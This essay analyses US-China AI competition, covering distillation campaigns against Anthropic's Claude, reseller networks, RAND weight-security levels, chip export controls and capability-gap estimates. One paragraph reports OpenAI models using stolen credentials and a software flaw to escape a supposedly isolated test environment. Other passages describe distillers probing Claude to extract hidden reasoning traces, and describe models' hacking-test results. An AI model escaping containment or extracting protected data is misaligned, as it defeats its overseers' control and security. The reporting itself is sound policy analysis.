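The simplest check, a location block, stops a casual user in Hefei but not one who connects through a server in Japan. Resellers known as "transfer stations" open accounts in permitted countries and relay their customers' requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. According to ASIS International, a House committee found in April 2026 that Chinese users had kept their access through such intermediaries even after American developers tightened their controls.

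Anthropic can require an identity check when it sees signs of resale or of use from China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that fail. These checks catch people who sign up under invented names, but some resellers use access keys stolen from real customers, so the name on the account is genuine. Ownership screening catches a Singapore subsidiary that gives its parent company's name, but not a company that hides its owner. Anthropic says the Chinese developer MiniMax ran a reseller through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

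Users may not know that they are using an American model. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from Kimi or DeepSeek. One customer, probably connected to the Chinese army, was analysing footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau also received Claude's help this way. Anthropic could not have screened these customers because it had no dealings with them, so it had to catch the companies forwarding their requests.

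Nationality is harder to check than location or ownership, and Woodward and Rogoyski blame this for the worldwide shutdown in June 2026. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, and a bank card shows where the bank is, but neither shows citizenship. When a company buys access for 5,000 employees, the provider knows who the company is but not who the employees are. If a software firm builds an app on the API, the provider may never learn who uses it. Anthropic would have needed its business customers to check the citizenship of their staff and users within 90 minutes. With a year's notice, it could probably have built a system for this, as banks have for their customers, though many users would object to showing a passport to use a chatbot.

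These checks still have some value despite the leaks. Resellers can disappear without warning, and some keep copies of everything their customers send. A weapons institute has good reason not to send secret work through one to an American server. Some institutions take the risk anyway. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

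### Weights

A thief needs the weights only once, so the defence has to be much better than a system of account checks. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) described 38 ways of attacking them and set out five levels of security, according to the attacker each would probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Ordinary operations by the world's leading state hacking agencies.
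5. Those agencies' highest-priority operations, with up to 1,000 experts and a budget of $1 billion.

RAND thought security level 5, which is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, was not yet achievable and would take years of work with help from national security agencies. If the Chinese government shared Aschenbrenner's beliefs about strong AI, the best American model would justify such an operation.

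Developers have since described better defences, but none that strong. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a security standard with more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to weights. Anthropic designed it to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, and explicitly excluded state programmes that target the company specifically. Google DeepMind has used RAND's levels as targets for future models. The public has mostly had to rely on the companies' own statements about what security they have achieved.

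Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, which works because the files are so large. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection could transfer in under 40 minutes. At one megabyte per second, the transfer would take about a month, long enough that someone might detect it. The limit is harder to maintain when the developer has to send copies to data centres around the world to serve its customers.

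The known leaks of model weights came from people who had permission to have the files, not from elite hackers. In 2023 Meta gave researchers its first LLaMA model on request, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. The next year an employee of a Mistral customer leaked a model that Mistral had shared for early testing. Neither company was guarding its model as closely as Anthropic guards Claude's weights.

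We can't infer much from a lack of reported thefts by governments, because a careful spy would copy the file and leave the original in place, so the theft could go unnoticed. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in July 2026, OpenAI's models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get out of a test environment the company believed was isolated. The models did not take any weights with them, but the incident shows that a leading developer can be wrong about which of its systems are isolated.

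### What a few million answers can teach

A laboratory that distills a model normally starts with one of its own, which has already learned language, facts and some programming. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, gives a small example. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model further.

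A few thousand examples can help because the student model already has most of the knowledge it needs. It may be able to produce every step of a proof but rarely put the steps in a good order. Worked solutions help more than bare answers, so people distilling a model particularly want its reasoning trace, the working it writes out before it replies.

The answers can't pass on everything the model can do, because they only show how it responded to the questions somebody asked. If a developer collected 16 million answers averaging 2,000 tokens each, it would have 32 billion tokens. Alibaba says it trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion, more than a thousand times as many. The answers might teach a model to debug a program, but they would contain only a small part of the stronger model's knowledge of, say, maritime law. A model trained on them will also make mistakes that the stronger model never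 made, so the answers don't show it how to recover from those mistakes.

The skills that distillation does pass on may be broad, though. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distilled models became more capable in biology and hacking even when few of the answers concerned those subjects, because better reasoning helps with almost everything. If so, a developer can't keep dangerous abilities from being copied just by having its model refuse dangerous questions. Distillation also doesn't transfer the original model's safeguards.

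According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. With reliable scores, a model can learn from its own attempts instead of only imitating the examples it has collected. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build the exercises for this kind of training.

### Anthropic's counts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

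The numbers then grew quickly. In June, as Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, reported, the company blamed operators linked to Alibaba for 28 million responses. Anthropic published much larger figures in September:

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
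| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These add up to about 190 million, which news reports have rounded to nearly 200 million. Some of the growth may reflect better detection rather than more distillation.

The number of exchanges may also overstate the number of training examples. It includes customer requests that Moonshot forwarded, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved at least a portion of them. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. The totals could also be too low, because SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and sales between other companies don't appear in Anthropic's logs. So 190 million measures how much traffic got through before Anthropic stopped it, and is only a rough guide to how much the Chinese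 models learned.

### Accusations, denials and what outsiders can confirm

According to Just Security, OpenAI made similar claims to a House committee in February, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' answers.

The US government has backed the companies, but officials describe the results of distillation differently. An April memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mainly Chinese entities of industrial-scale campaigns to copy US models. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he also said the copies lack the originals' full capabilities. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), released in September,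 makes a stronger claim. It describes distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategies and says the Chinese government probably knew about it.

The agencies can see evidence that the public can't, but the advisory contains obvious mistakes. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 didn't come out until that August. It also says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was offline from 12 June to 1 July, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. That left time for some late training on Fable 5's answers, but hardly enough to build the model around them. Moonshot says K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture.

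China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless. Its statement, translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), defends distillation as a neutral technique and says American developers have distilled Chinese models too. The ministry has a fair point about the technique, which developers everywhere use. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that American AI companies face lawsuits for training on other people's work. But neither point addresses the charge that Chinese companies used false identities to get answers from a service that had refused them access.

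Chinese researchers' own papers confirm that they train models on answers from American models. In one April 2025 paper that Reuters reviewed, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. But these papers cover openly described research and don't confirm the fraudulent accounts or anything like 151 million exchanges.

The public depends largely on Anthropic for this evidence, and Anthropic wants tighter controls on its Chinese competitors. Anthropic says it identified the developers from technical traces, such as request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. The method is sensible, but outsiders can't repeat it without the logs.

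Anonymous sources in China lend the accusations some support. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that people familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation had slowed both companies. The safeguards could hardly have slowed them if neither had been distilling American models. American officials and people close to the Chinese developers disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains.

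### Making answers harder to use

When Anthropic recognises a distillation campaign, it tries to trace the accounts to one organisation so it can ban them together. It also shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full trace, but distillers look for ways to make Claude reveal the full version. One distiller ran more than 12,000 test requests. Most failed, but it then used the successful methods in a larger campaign.

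The three agencies suggest that developers subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. A laboratory that doesn't notice will train on bad examples instead of opening new accounts, but the agencies say Chinese developers already check the quality of what they collect. Some suspects will also be honest customers who ask many similar questions, and they would unknowingly pay for worse answers.

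Distillers can also move to a developer with weaker defences. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable 5's hacking skills and turned to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model. The Business Times' source says Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta as answers from Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to get. A distiller needs only one good model to copy, so Anthropic's safeguards do much more to protect Anthropic than to preserve the American lead. Developers therefore need to share what they find, which Anthropic says it does.

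Governments could add penalties, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that an earlier American plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment, according to the Reuters review.

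### Models anyone can download

None of these defences applies once a developer has published a model's weights. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published. Moonshot could run it on its own machines and collect as many answers as it liked.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that no single country can contain models that people everywhere can copy and adapt. Hugging Face already hosted more than two million public models in 2025, and compressed versions of some run on home computers. He cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. If governments restrict such models without offering an alternative, he expects users to turn to suppliers nobody monitors. He would rather build checks into the chips that run models, though he accepts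 that chips already in use are a problem.

American encryption controls failed in much the way Gomes describes. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies typically sold foreigners versions with short keys. In 1995 a French student broke one of these in eight days using borrowed computers. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP had spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters also printed the program's source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export versions of encryption, and that attackers could use this to read supposedly secure traffic.

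The comparison with PGP works well for Kimi K3, which American officials also cannot take back, but badly for Claude. A few good programmers could write an encryption program, while training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and takes scarce chips. The strongest American models also stay on their providers' servers, so users have no source code to print or file to share. PGP remained useful for years, whereas the best model in the world 18 months ago is now mediocre. A control on a model could therefore be worth having even if it held for only a year or two.

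The United States can still withhold only the advantage that its best closed model has over the best open one. In July 2026 that advantage was large for some tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American test in which models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the program that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest closed models gained full control of the program in about 20 cases, while the open model Kimi K3 never did. Restricting access to the closed models would have denied the Hefei laboratory a real advantage in hacking, but would have made no difference for tasks that an open model does well enough.

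### Measuring what gets through

Anthropic's reports count only the accounts it caught, so they don't show how many it missed. An independent auditor with access to several developers' logs could estimate how many accounts those developers missed. Suppose one detection method flags 1,000 accounts, another flags 800, and 400 appear on both lists. The second method caught 40 per cent of the accounts flagged by the first. If the methods are independent, it also caught about 40 per cent of all such accounts, which puts the total at about 2,000. The two lists together contain 1,400 accounts, so both methods missed about 600. An account that evades one method probably evades the other as well, so the true number would be higher.

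Auditors could also pose as the laboratory in Hefei, buy access from resellers, and record the price and how long each account lasted. If resellers charged three times what Anthropic does, the controls would be costing distillers a lot, but a price below Anthropic's would suggest that stolen access was plentiful. The same auditors should check a sample of the banned accounts to find out how many belonged to innocent customers and whether the evidence pointed to the companies Anthropic named.

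Anthropic has already promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and it could extend that access to these logs. It could also publish its distillation experiments in enough detail for others to repeat them. The obvious test for weights is to have a government team try to steal them, with the developer's permission, and then publish the highest RAND security level at which the defences held.

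## Whether withholding slows China, and by how much

Even a leaky control can slow Chinese developers down, while one that nobody evades makes no difference if they didn't need what it withheld. To tell whether controls have slowed them, we need to know how far behind Chinese models are and how far behind they would have been without the controls. Only the first can be measured, and even those estimates ranged from two to eight months for a single model in 2026.

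### Why the estimates of the gap differ

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with American models two months old. CAISI (2026) ran its own tests and found V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI uses a method exam boards developed to compare pupils who sit different papers. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI estimated these values from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then compared the dates on which American and Chinese models reached the same ability.

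On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, as four of CAISI's results show:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions, public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
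| OTIS-AIME (school mathematics, public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

Developers can train on questions like those in the public tests, and scores on those tests are now so high that a better model can barely improve on them. The private tests have neither problem. CAISI also committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, so its estimate of an eight-month gap is more believable than the two months implied by the tests DeepSeek selected. Even DeepSeek acknowledges a gap of about three to six months in its technical paper, as quoted in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

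The gap also depends on the skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model, released in June, about six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks, but nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. The institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models through most of 2025, so these models had been catching up in hacking.

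Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated that open-weight models lag the frontier by about four months. But the estimate covers open models from every country and leaves out closed Chinese ones. If Alibaba keeps its best models closed, the open-weight lag could grow without Alibaba falling behind.

The figures from autumn 2026 look even harder to reconcile. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the best Chinese model was 3 per cent behind, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. On LiveBench, a public ranking, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. By contrast, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) cites an index on which Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 65 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 47, a gap of 28 per cent. It also reports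 Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

Percentages like these depend heavily on how hard the test is, so months are a better unit. A reasonable estimate of the overall gap at the end of 2026 is six to seven months. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives six and a half. The gap was larger in 2023, when Chinese developers took about a year to match GPT-4, but the estimates since April are too rough to show whether it is still shrinking. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington keep describing China as catching up, although it has consistently been behind in evaluations over the past year.

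All these estimates compare models after release, so they understate the progress of any developer, American or Chinese, that keeps its best model to itself for three months.

### How long one lead lasted

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) allows a more concrete measurement because it tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack that American models had attempted a few months earlier. The target is a company network of about 20 machines. A model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

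Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two most reliable American models.

American models first completed this attack in April 2026. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so for about three months only the United States had models that could do this. K3's one success is not clearly worse than GPT-5.5's two, since a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time would succeed at most once in about 15 per cent of sets of ten attempts.

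By July, the best American models had become much more reliable, and K3 still couldn't take full control of the browser software in the exploit tests. Woodward and Rogoyski call the gap "real but narrowing", but caution that K3's overall hacking score comes from a single benchmark, so the margin of error is wide.

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards. Ordinary customers would get less help because those safeguards would be on, so a criminal might find the less guarded K3 more useful than the scores suggest. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so none of the results shows that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

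Reliability matters less to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, 20 independent attempts would have an 88 per cent chance of producing at least one success, provided the failures went unnoticed. Repeated attempts are cheap with some Chinese models. UK AISI estimated that a full-length attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

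Three months was still long enough to be useful, because companies with early access to the American models could look for their own weaknesses and fix some of them before anyone could download a model with similar abilities.

### Four per cent, eleven times and sixteen times

Supporters of chip controls often point out how little computing power China has. In its 2028 paper, Anthropic says that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The figure matches the one in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire 2025), which argues for keeping the controls.

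McGuire multiplied the number of chips each company might make by their processing power. His 4 per cent figure generously assumes that Huawei makes two million chips, against Nvidia's 6.75 million. Huawei would then make 30 per cent as many chips, but they would average only about a seventh of the power of Nvidia's. In his median case Huawei makes one million chips, and the figure falls below 3 per cent.

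These quantities were all assumptions drawn from company roadmaps and estimates that disagreed widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire counted only new chips from one company on each side, so he left out China's other chipmakers and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already owned, had smuggled in or were renting abroad.

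McGuire's estimate leaves out China's other chipmakers, which is a sizeable omission. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* (2026) puts deliveries by all Chinese makers at 1.65 million AI chips, about twice McGuire's generous figure for Huawei in 2025. But McGuire's broad conclusion still holds, because even if all of those chips had matched Huawei's best, they would have equalled only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output that year.

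Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, disagrees. Its spokesperson told The Wire China (2026) that China's ability to produce competitive AI systems at scale "is a fact". Individual Chinese systems may be competitive without changing the totals much.

The claim that the United States could have eleven times China's compute also comes from Anthropic's paper, which takes it from a study of what would happen if Washington tightened its restrictions. 80,000 Hours says the United States already has roughly 16 times as much. Tightening the controls should raise the ratio, so the two figures can't be measuring the same thing. They may differ, for instance, on whether chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count as Chinese.

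A third figure, in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, is that American firms account for 96 per cent of global capacity. The figure classifies chips by the company that designed them, so an Nvidia chip in Shanghai counts as American. It shows how much the world depends on American designs, but is little help in estimating what Chinese developers can use.

The United States has far more compute than China, which makes the short lag between their models surprising. McGuire says the compute used in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year. If models improved only through extra compute, a country that trained its best model with a sixteenth as much compute as the leader would be about 23 months behind. A country six and a half months behind would have used a little under half as much as the leader.

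This is a crude calculation, because countries don't put all their compute into one model. American compute is divided among several developers and also serves hundreds of millions of users, so a Chinese company that concentrates its chips on one training run can get closer to American developers than the national totals imply. Chinese developers may also get more out of each chip, and they have learned from American models. Nobody has shown how much each of these factors contributes.

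### What the chip controls have done

The controls have clearly reduced China's supply of chips. American and allied restrictions on chipmaking equipment have limited SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to technology that Nvidia last used for an AI chip in 2020. McGuire cites an estimate that in 2025 Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations; its best chip uses two) but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked the fast memory that the United States had also restricted. DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its main constraint.

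It is less clear that the shortage has slowed the models' development. The London think tank Chatham House argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that Chinese developers are adapting to their lack of hardware. DeepSeek, for example, made gains through better memory management and synthetic data, which is training material written by a model.

Anthropic replies that efficiency increases what developers can do with their compute but can't replace it. A method that lets DeepSeek train a model with half the chips also lets an American company train a better model with the chips it has, and DeepSeek publishes many of its methods. Efficiency therefore helps China reach any given level of ability sooner, but it closes the gap with the United States only if Chinese developers find such methods faster than American developers copy them. Developers also need chips to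 run the experiments that lead to these methods.

Chinese chips have improved, too. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018, but only three times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C at the time of the comparison. McGuire, using a different measure, put the gap at about five times in late 2025 and expected it to reach seventeen times by late 2027. The next chip on Huawei's roadmap was less powerful than the 910C.

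McGuire offers a possible explanation for this reversal. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024, so many of the 910Cs may not have been made in China. If so, some of China's apparent progress in chipmaking came from TSMC dies that the controls failed to block.

Huawei's AI chip sales are growing despite the controls. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026) gives the 2025 figure as $7.5 billion. Opponents can fairly say that the controls helped create this demand, though Beijing has also pressed companies to buy Chinese chips. But revenue is a poor measure of computing power, because a company can charge more when chips are scarce.

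The record since 2022 can't show how well strict controls would work, because Chinese developers still had American chips. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on such chips in South-East Asia. Supporters of controls conclude that closing this route would slow China much more. Opponents can answer that the controls have leaked for four years, as they predicted, and that Chinese companies will find another route.

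The American Action Forum notes that Western export controls delayed the Soviet bloc's acquisition of technology but did not prevent it. Delay is also a fair standard for the chip controls, since few of their supporters expect that China will never make good chips.

### The delays of November 2026

The first reports of specific delays came within days of the November rule on rented compute. According to a Reuters story in The Business Times, Z.ai had planned to release its flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

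The rule took effect only on the 19th and gave existing suppliers 90 days to get a licence, so it can hardly have caused Z.ai to miss its November date. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week. The company claims a new design lets the model match others about three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm this, the flagship's delay will matter less.

Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers suppliers outside China. According to a person with knowledge of its operations, the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all overseas compute. Its next model, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027 instead of January.

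A longer interval between releases would hurt Moonshot more than a single late release. Suppose each new Kimi model is seven months behind the American frontier when it comes out. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, it is 13 months behind just before the next release, and if it releases one every twelve months, it is 19 months behind. China as a whole would fall that far behind only if Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai slowed down too.

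These accounts come from a few unnamed people, and the other outlets that repeated them have not independently confirmed them. Employees may blame American restrictions for ordinary engineering problems, especially at a company like Z.ai, whose shareholders are waiting for the product. They might also blame the restrictions in the hope of winning subsidies from Beijing. Moonshot's reported behaviour is consistent with the accounts, however. CNBC had already reported that it was looking for compute in Europe, and The Information reported that it had scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

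Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (2026), the American government's international broadcaster, that he expects the two kinds of restriction to affect different stages of training. Pretraining, which gives a model its basic abilities, needs enormous computing power. Post-training then improves the model at particular tasks, often using examples from other models.

Blocking distillation slows the smaller updates first, while losing compute does more damage to the next flagship model. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than developers that also train on Chinese hardware. He says Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei.

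Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term but thinks Chinese AI could later become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Ahmed's article suggests the gap might reach nine months, which would be two or three months more than now but well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for.

### Chips, outputs and hosted access

There is much more evidence about the chip controls than about the others. Production estimates, prices and complaints from Chinese developers all show a chip shortage, but not how many months it has delayed China.

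The evidence is thinner for restrictions on outputs. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". It put some of its material in a classified annex, which outsiders can't assess. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason for K3's poor results on exploits. That would make sense if K3 had learned other skills from American models that refuse to help with exploits, but Moonshot denies that distillation explains its progress.

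A developer could directly test how much answers from a rival's model help by training two copies of the same model, one with those answers and one without, and comparing the results. The difference would still depend on how good the starting model was and how many answers it received.

There is the least evidence on how much hosted access helps China apart from distillation. A Chinese engineer with a Claude account can use it to write training code, find errors or plan experiments without collecting its answers as training data. Anthropic says such use helps Chinese developers close the gap, but doesn't estimate by how many months. The June letter provides little evidence, because Anthropic had already barred Chinese companies, Fable 5 was back within three weeks and other American models stayed available.

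An engineer who loses access to Claude can switch to Kimi or GLM, so the loss is only the difference in quality between them. That difference may be small for routine code. It would grow if the best closed models began to do much of the research themselves, so hosted access could be worth much more in 2028 than in 2025.

The three effects also can't be added together. A developer that can't collect answers from American models has to generate more training data with its own, which uses compute. A developer short of chips gets less out of any answers it collects. Blocking access to both could therefore slow a developer by more than the sum of the separate delays, although nobody has measured this.

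### What to look for in 2027

The grace period for existing suppliers runs until 17 February 2027, so models released before then will provide little evidence of the November rule's effect. After that, the best evidence will come from comparing Chinese developers with one another. If Moonshot and Alibaba slow down while DeepSeek and Z.ai keep their pace, the likely cause is the loss of overseas compute. If all four slow down equally, a more plausible explanation would be better safeguards against distillation or some problem they share.

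Supporters could claim success if Kimi K4 came out in mid-2027 or later and the best Chinese model was then at least a year behind on private tests such as PortBench. A delay to Kimi K4 would prove little on its own if Alibaba had already released a better model.

The strongest evidence against the controls would be a model no more than about six months behind that a Chinese company had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Chan calls the performance of such models "the real benchmark", and Triolo considers 2027 critical for showing whether Huawei's systems can stay reliable through a long training run. If Chinese developers stayed six months behind by renting chips in Europe or smuggling them, that would also count against the controls, though supporters would ask for stricter enforcement.

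The gap alone could mislead, because it also depends on how fast American developers move. Even if the controls were working well, China would catch up if American developers slowed down for safety reasons. The gap would also grow, with no help from the controls, if American models began to speed up research on their successors. CAISI's scale avoids this problem because it can be used to measure Chinese progress separately. American models gained roughly 460 points on it in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the best Chinese models gained only 200 points in eight months of 2027, Chinese development would have slowed, whatever had happened to the gap.

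## Whether the first to strong AI would gain a lasting advantage

At the end of 2026, the best American models were about six or seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. In most industries, that would be close to a tie. The race argument holds only if such a gap matters far more in AI, giving the first country to reach strong AI an advantage that a country arriving half a year later could never overcome.

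Supporters of the argument describe two ways the first to build strong AI could gain a lasting advantage. AI could speed up AI research, turning a small lead into a large one. The leader could also gain a military or hacking advantage big enough to use before anyone caught up.

### How a small lead could grow

Suppose American developers build a model that doubles the speed of AI research, and Chinese developers are six months behind. In those six months the Americans make a year's progress at the old pace. The Chinese developers then build an equally capable model, and their research speeds up too. They are still six months behind, but that gap now represents twice as much progress as before.

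If each better model sped up research further, the gap in ability would keep growing even if both countries made the same progress six months apart. The gap in time would grow only if the follower took longer than the leader to make that progress. Anthropic thinks a shortage of compute would slow the follower in this way. A developer with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds more improvements, and Anthropic expects this advantage to compound into a "durable lead".

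A follower also has an advantage, because it can skip the leader's failures. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, interviewed two contributors to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

### What a lead is worth at the present pace

METR also measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time. It counts length by how long a skilled person would need. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months, which is roughly the recent pace. A lead of *m* months then makes the leader's horizon 2<sup>m/4</sup> times as long as the follower's:

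| Lead | Ratio of horizons | Follower's horizon when the leader's is 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 8 hours |
| 6.5 months | 3 | about 5 hours |
| 12 months | 8 | 2 hours |
| 24 months | 64 | 15 minutes |

If faster research cut the doubling time to two months, a 12-month lead would be worth a factor of 64 instead of 8.

The table starts from 16 hours because METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of "at least" that length. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this was near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Two more years of doubling would take the horizon to about 1,000 hours, or half a working year, which METR couldn't confirm with its present tasks.

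The figures also depend on how often a model has to succeed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

Being able to do longer tasks is also not the same as having more power. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with answers that a computer can check, whereas an army has to deal with an enemy who reacts. A follower can also split a long project into short tasks and have people join the results, as the GTG-1002 hackers did. That takes more staff and time, but it makes a factor of eight a smaller advantage than it looks. The ratio could understate the advantage, though, if the leader's model no longer needed people to join the pieces. Thousands of copies of it could then work at once, which the follower's model could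 not do.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

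By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

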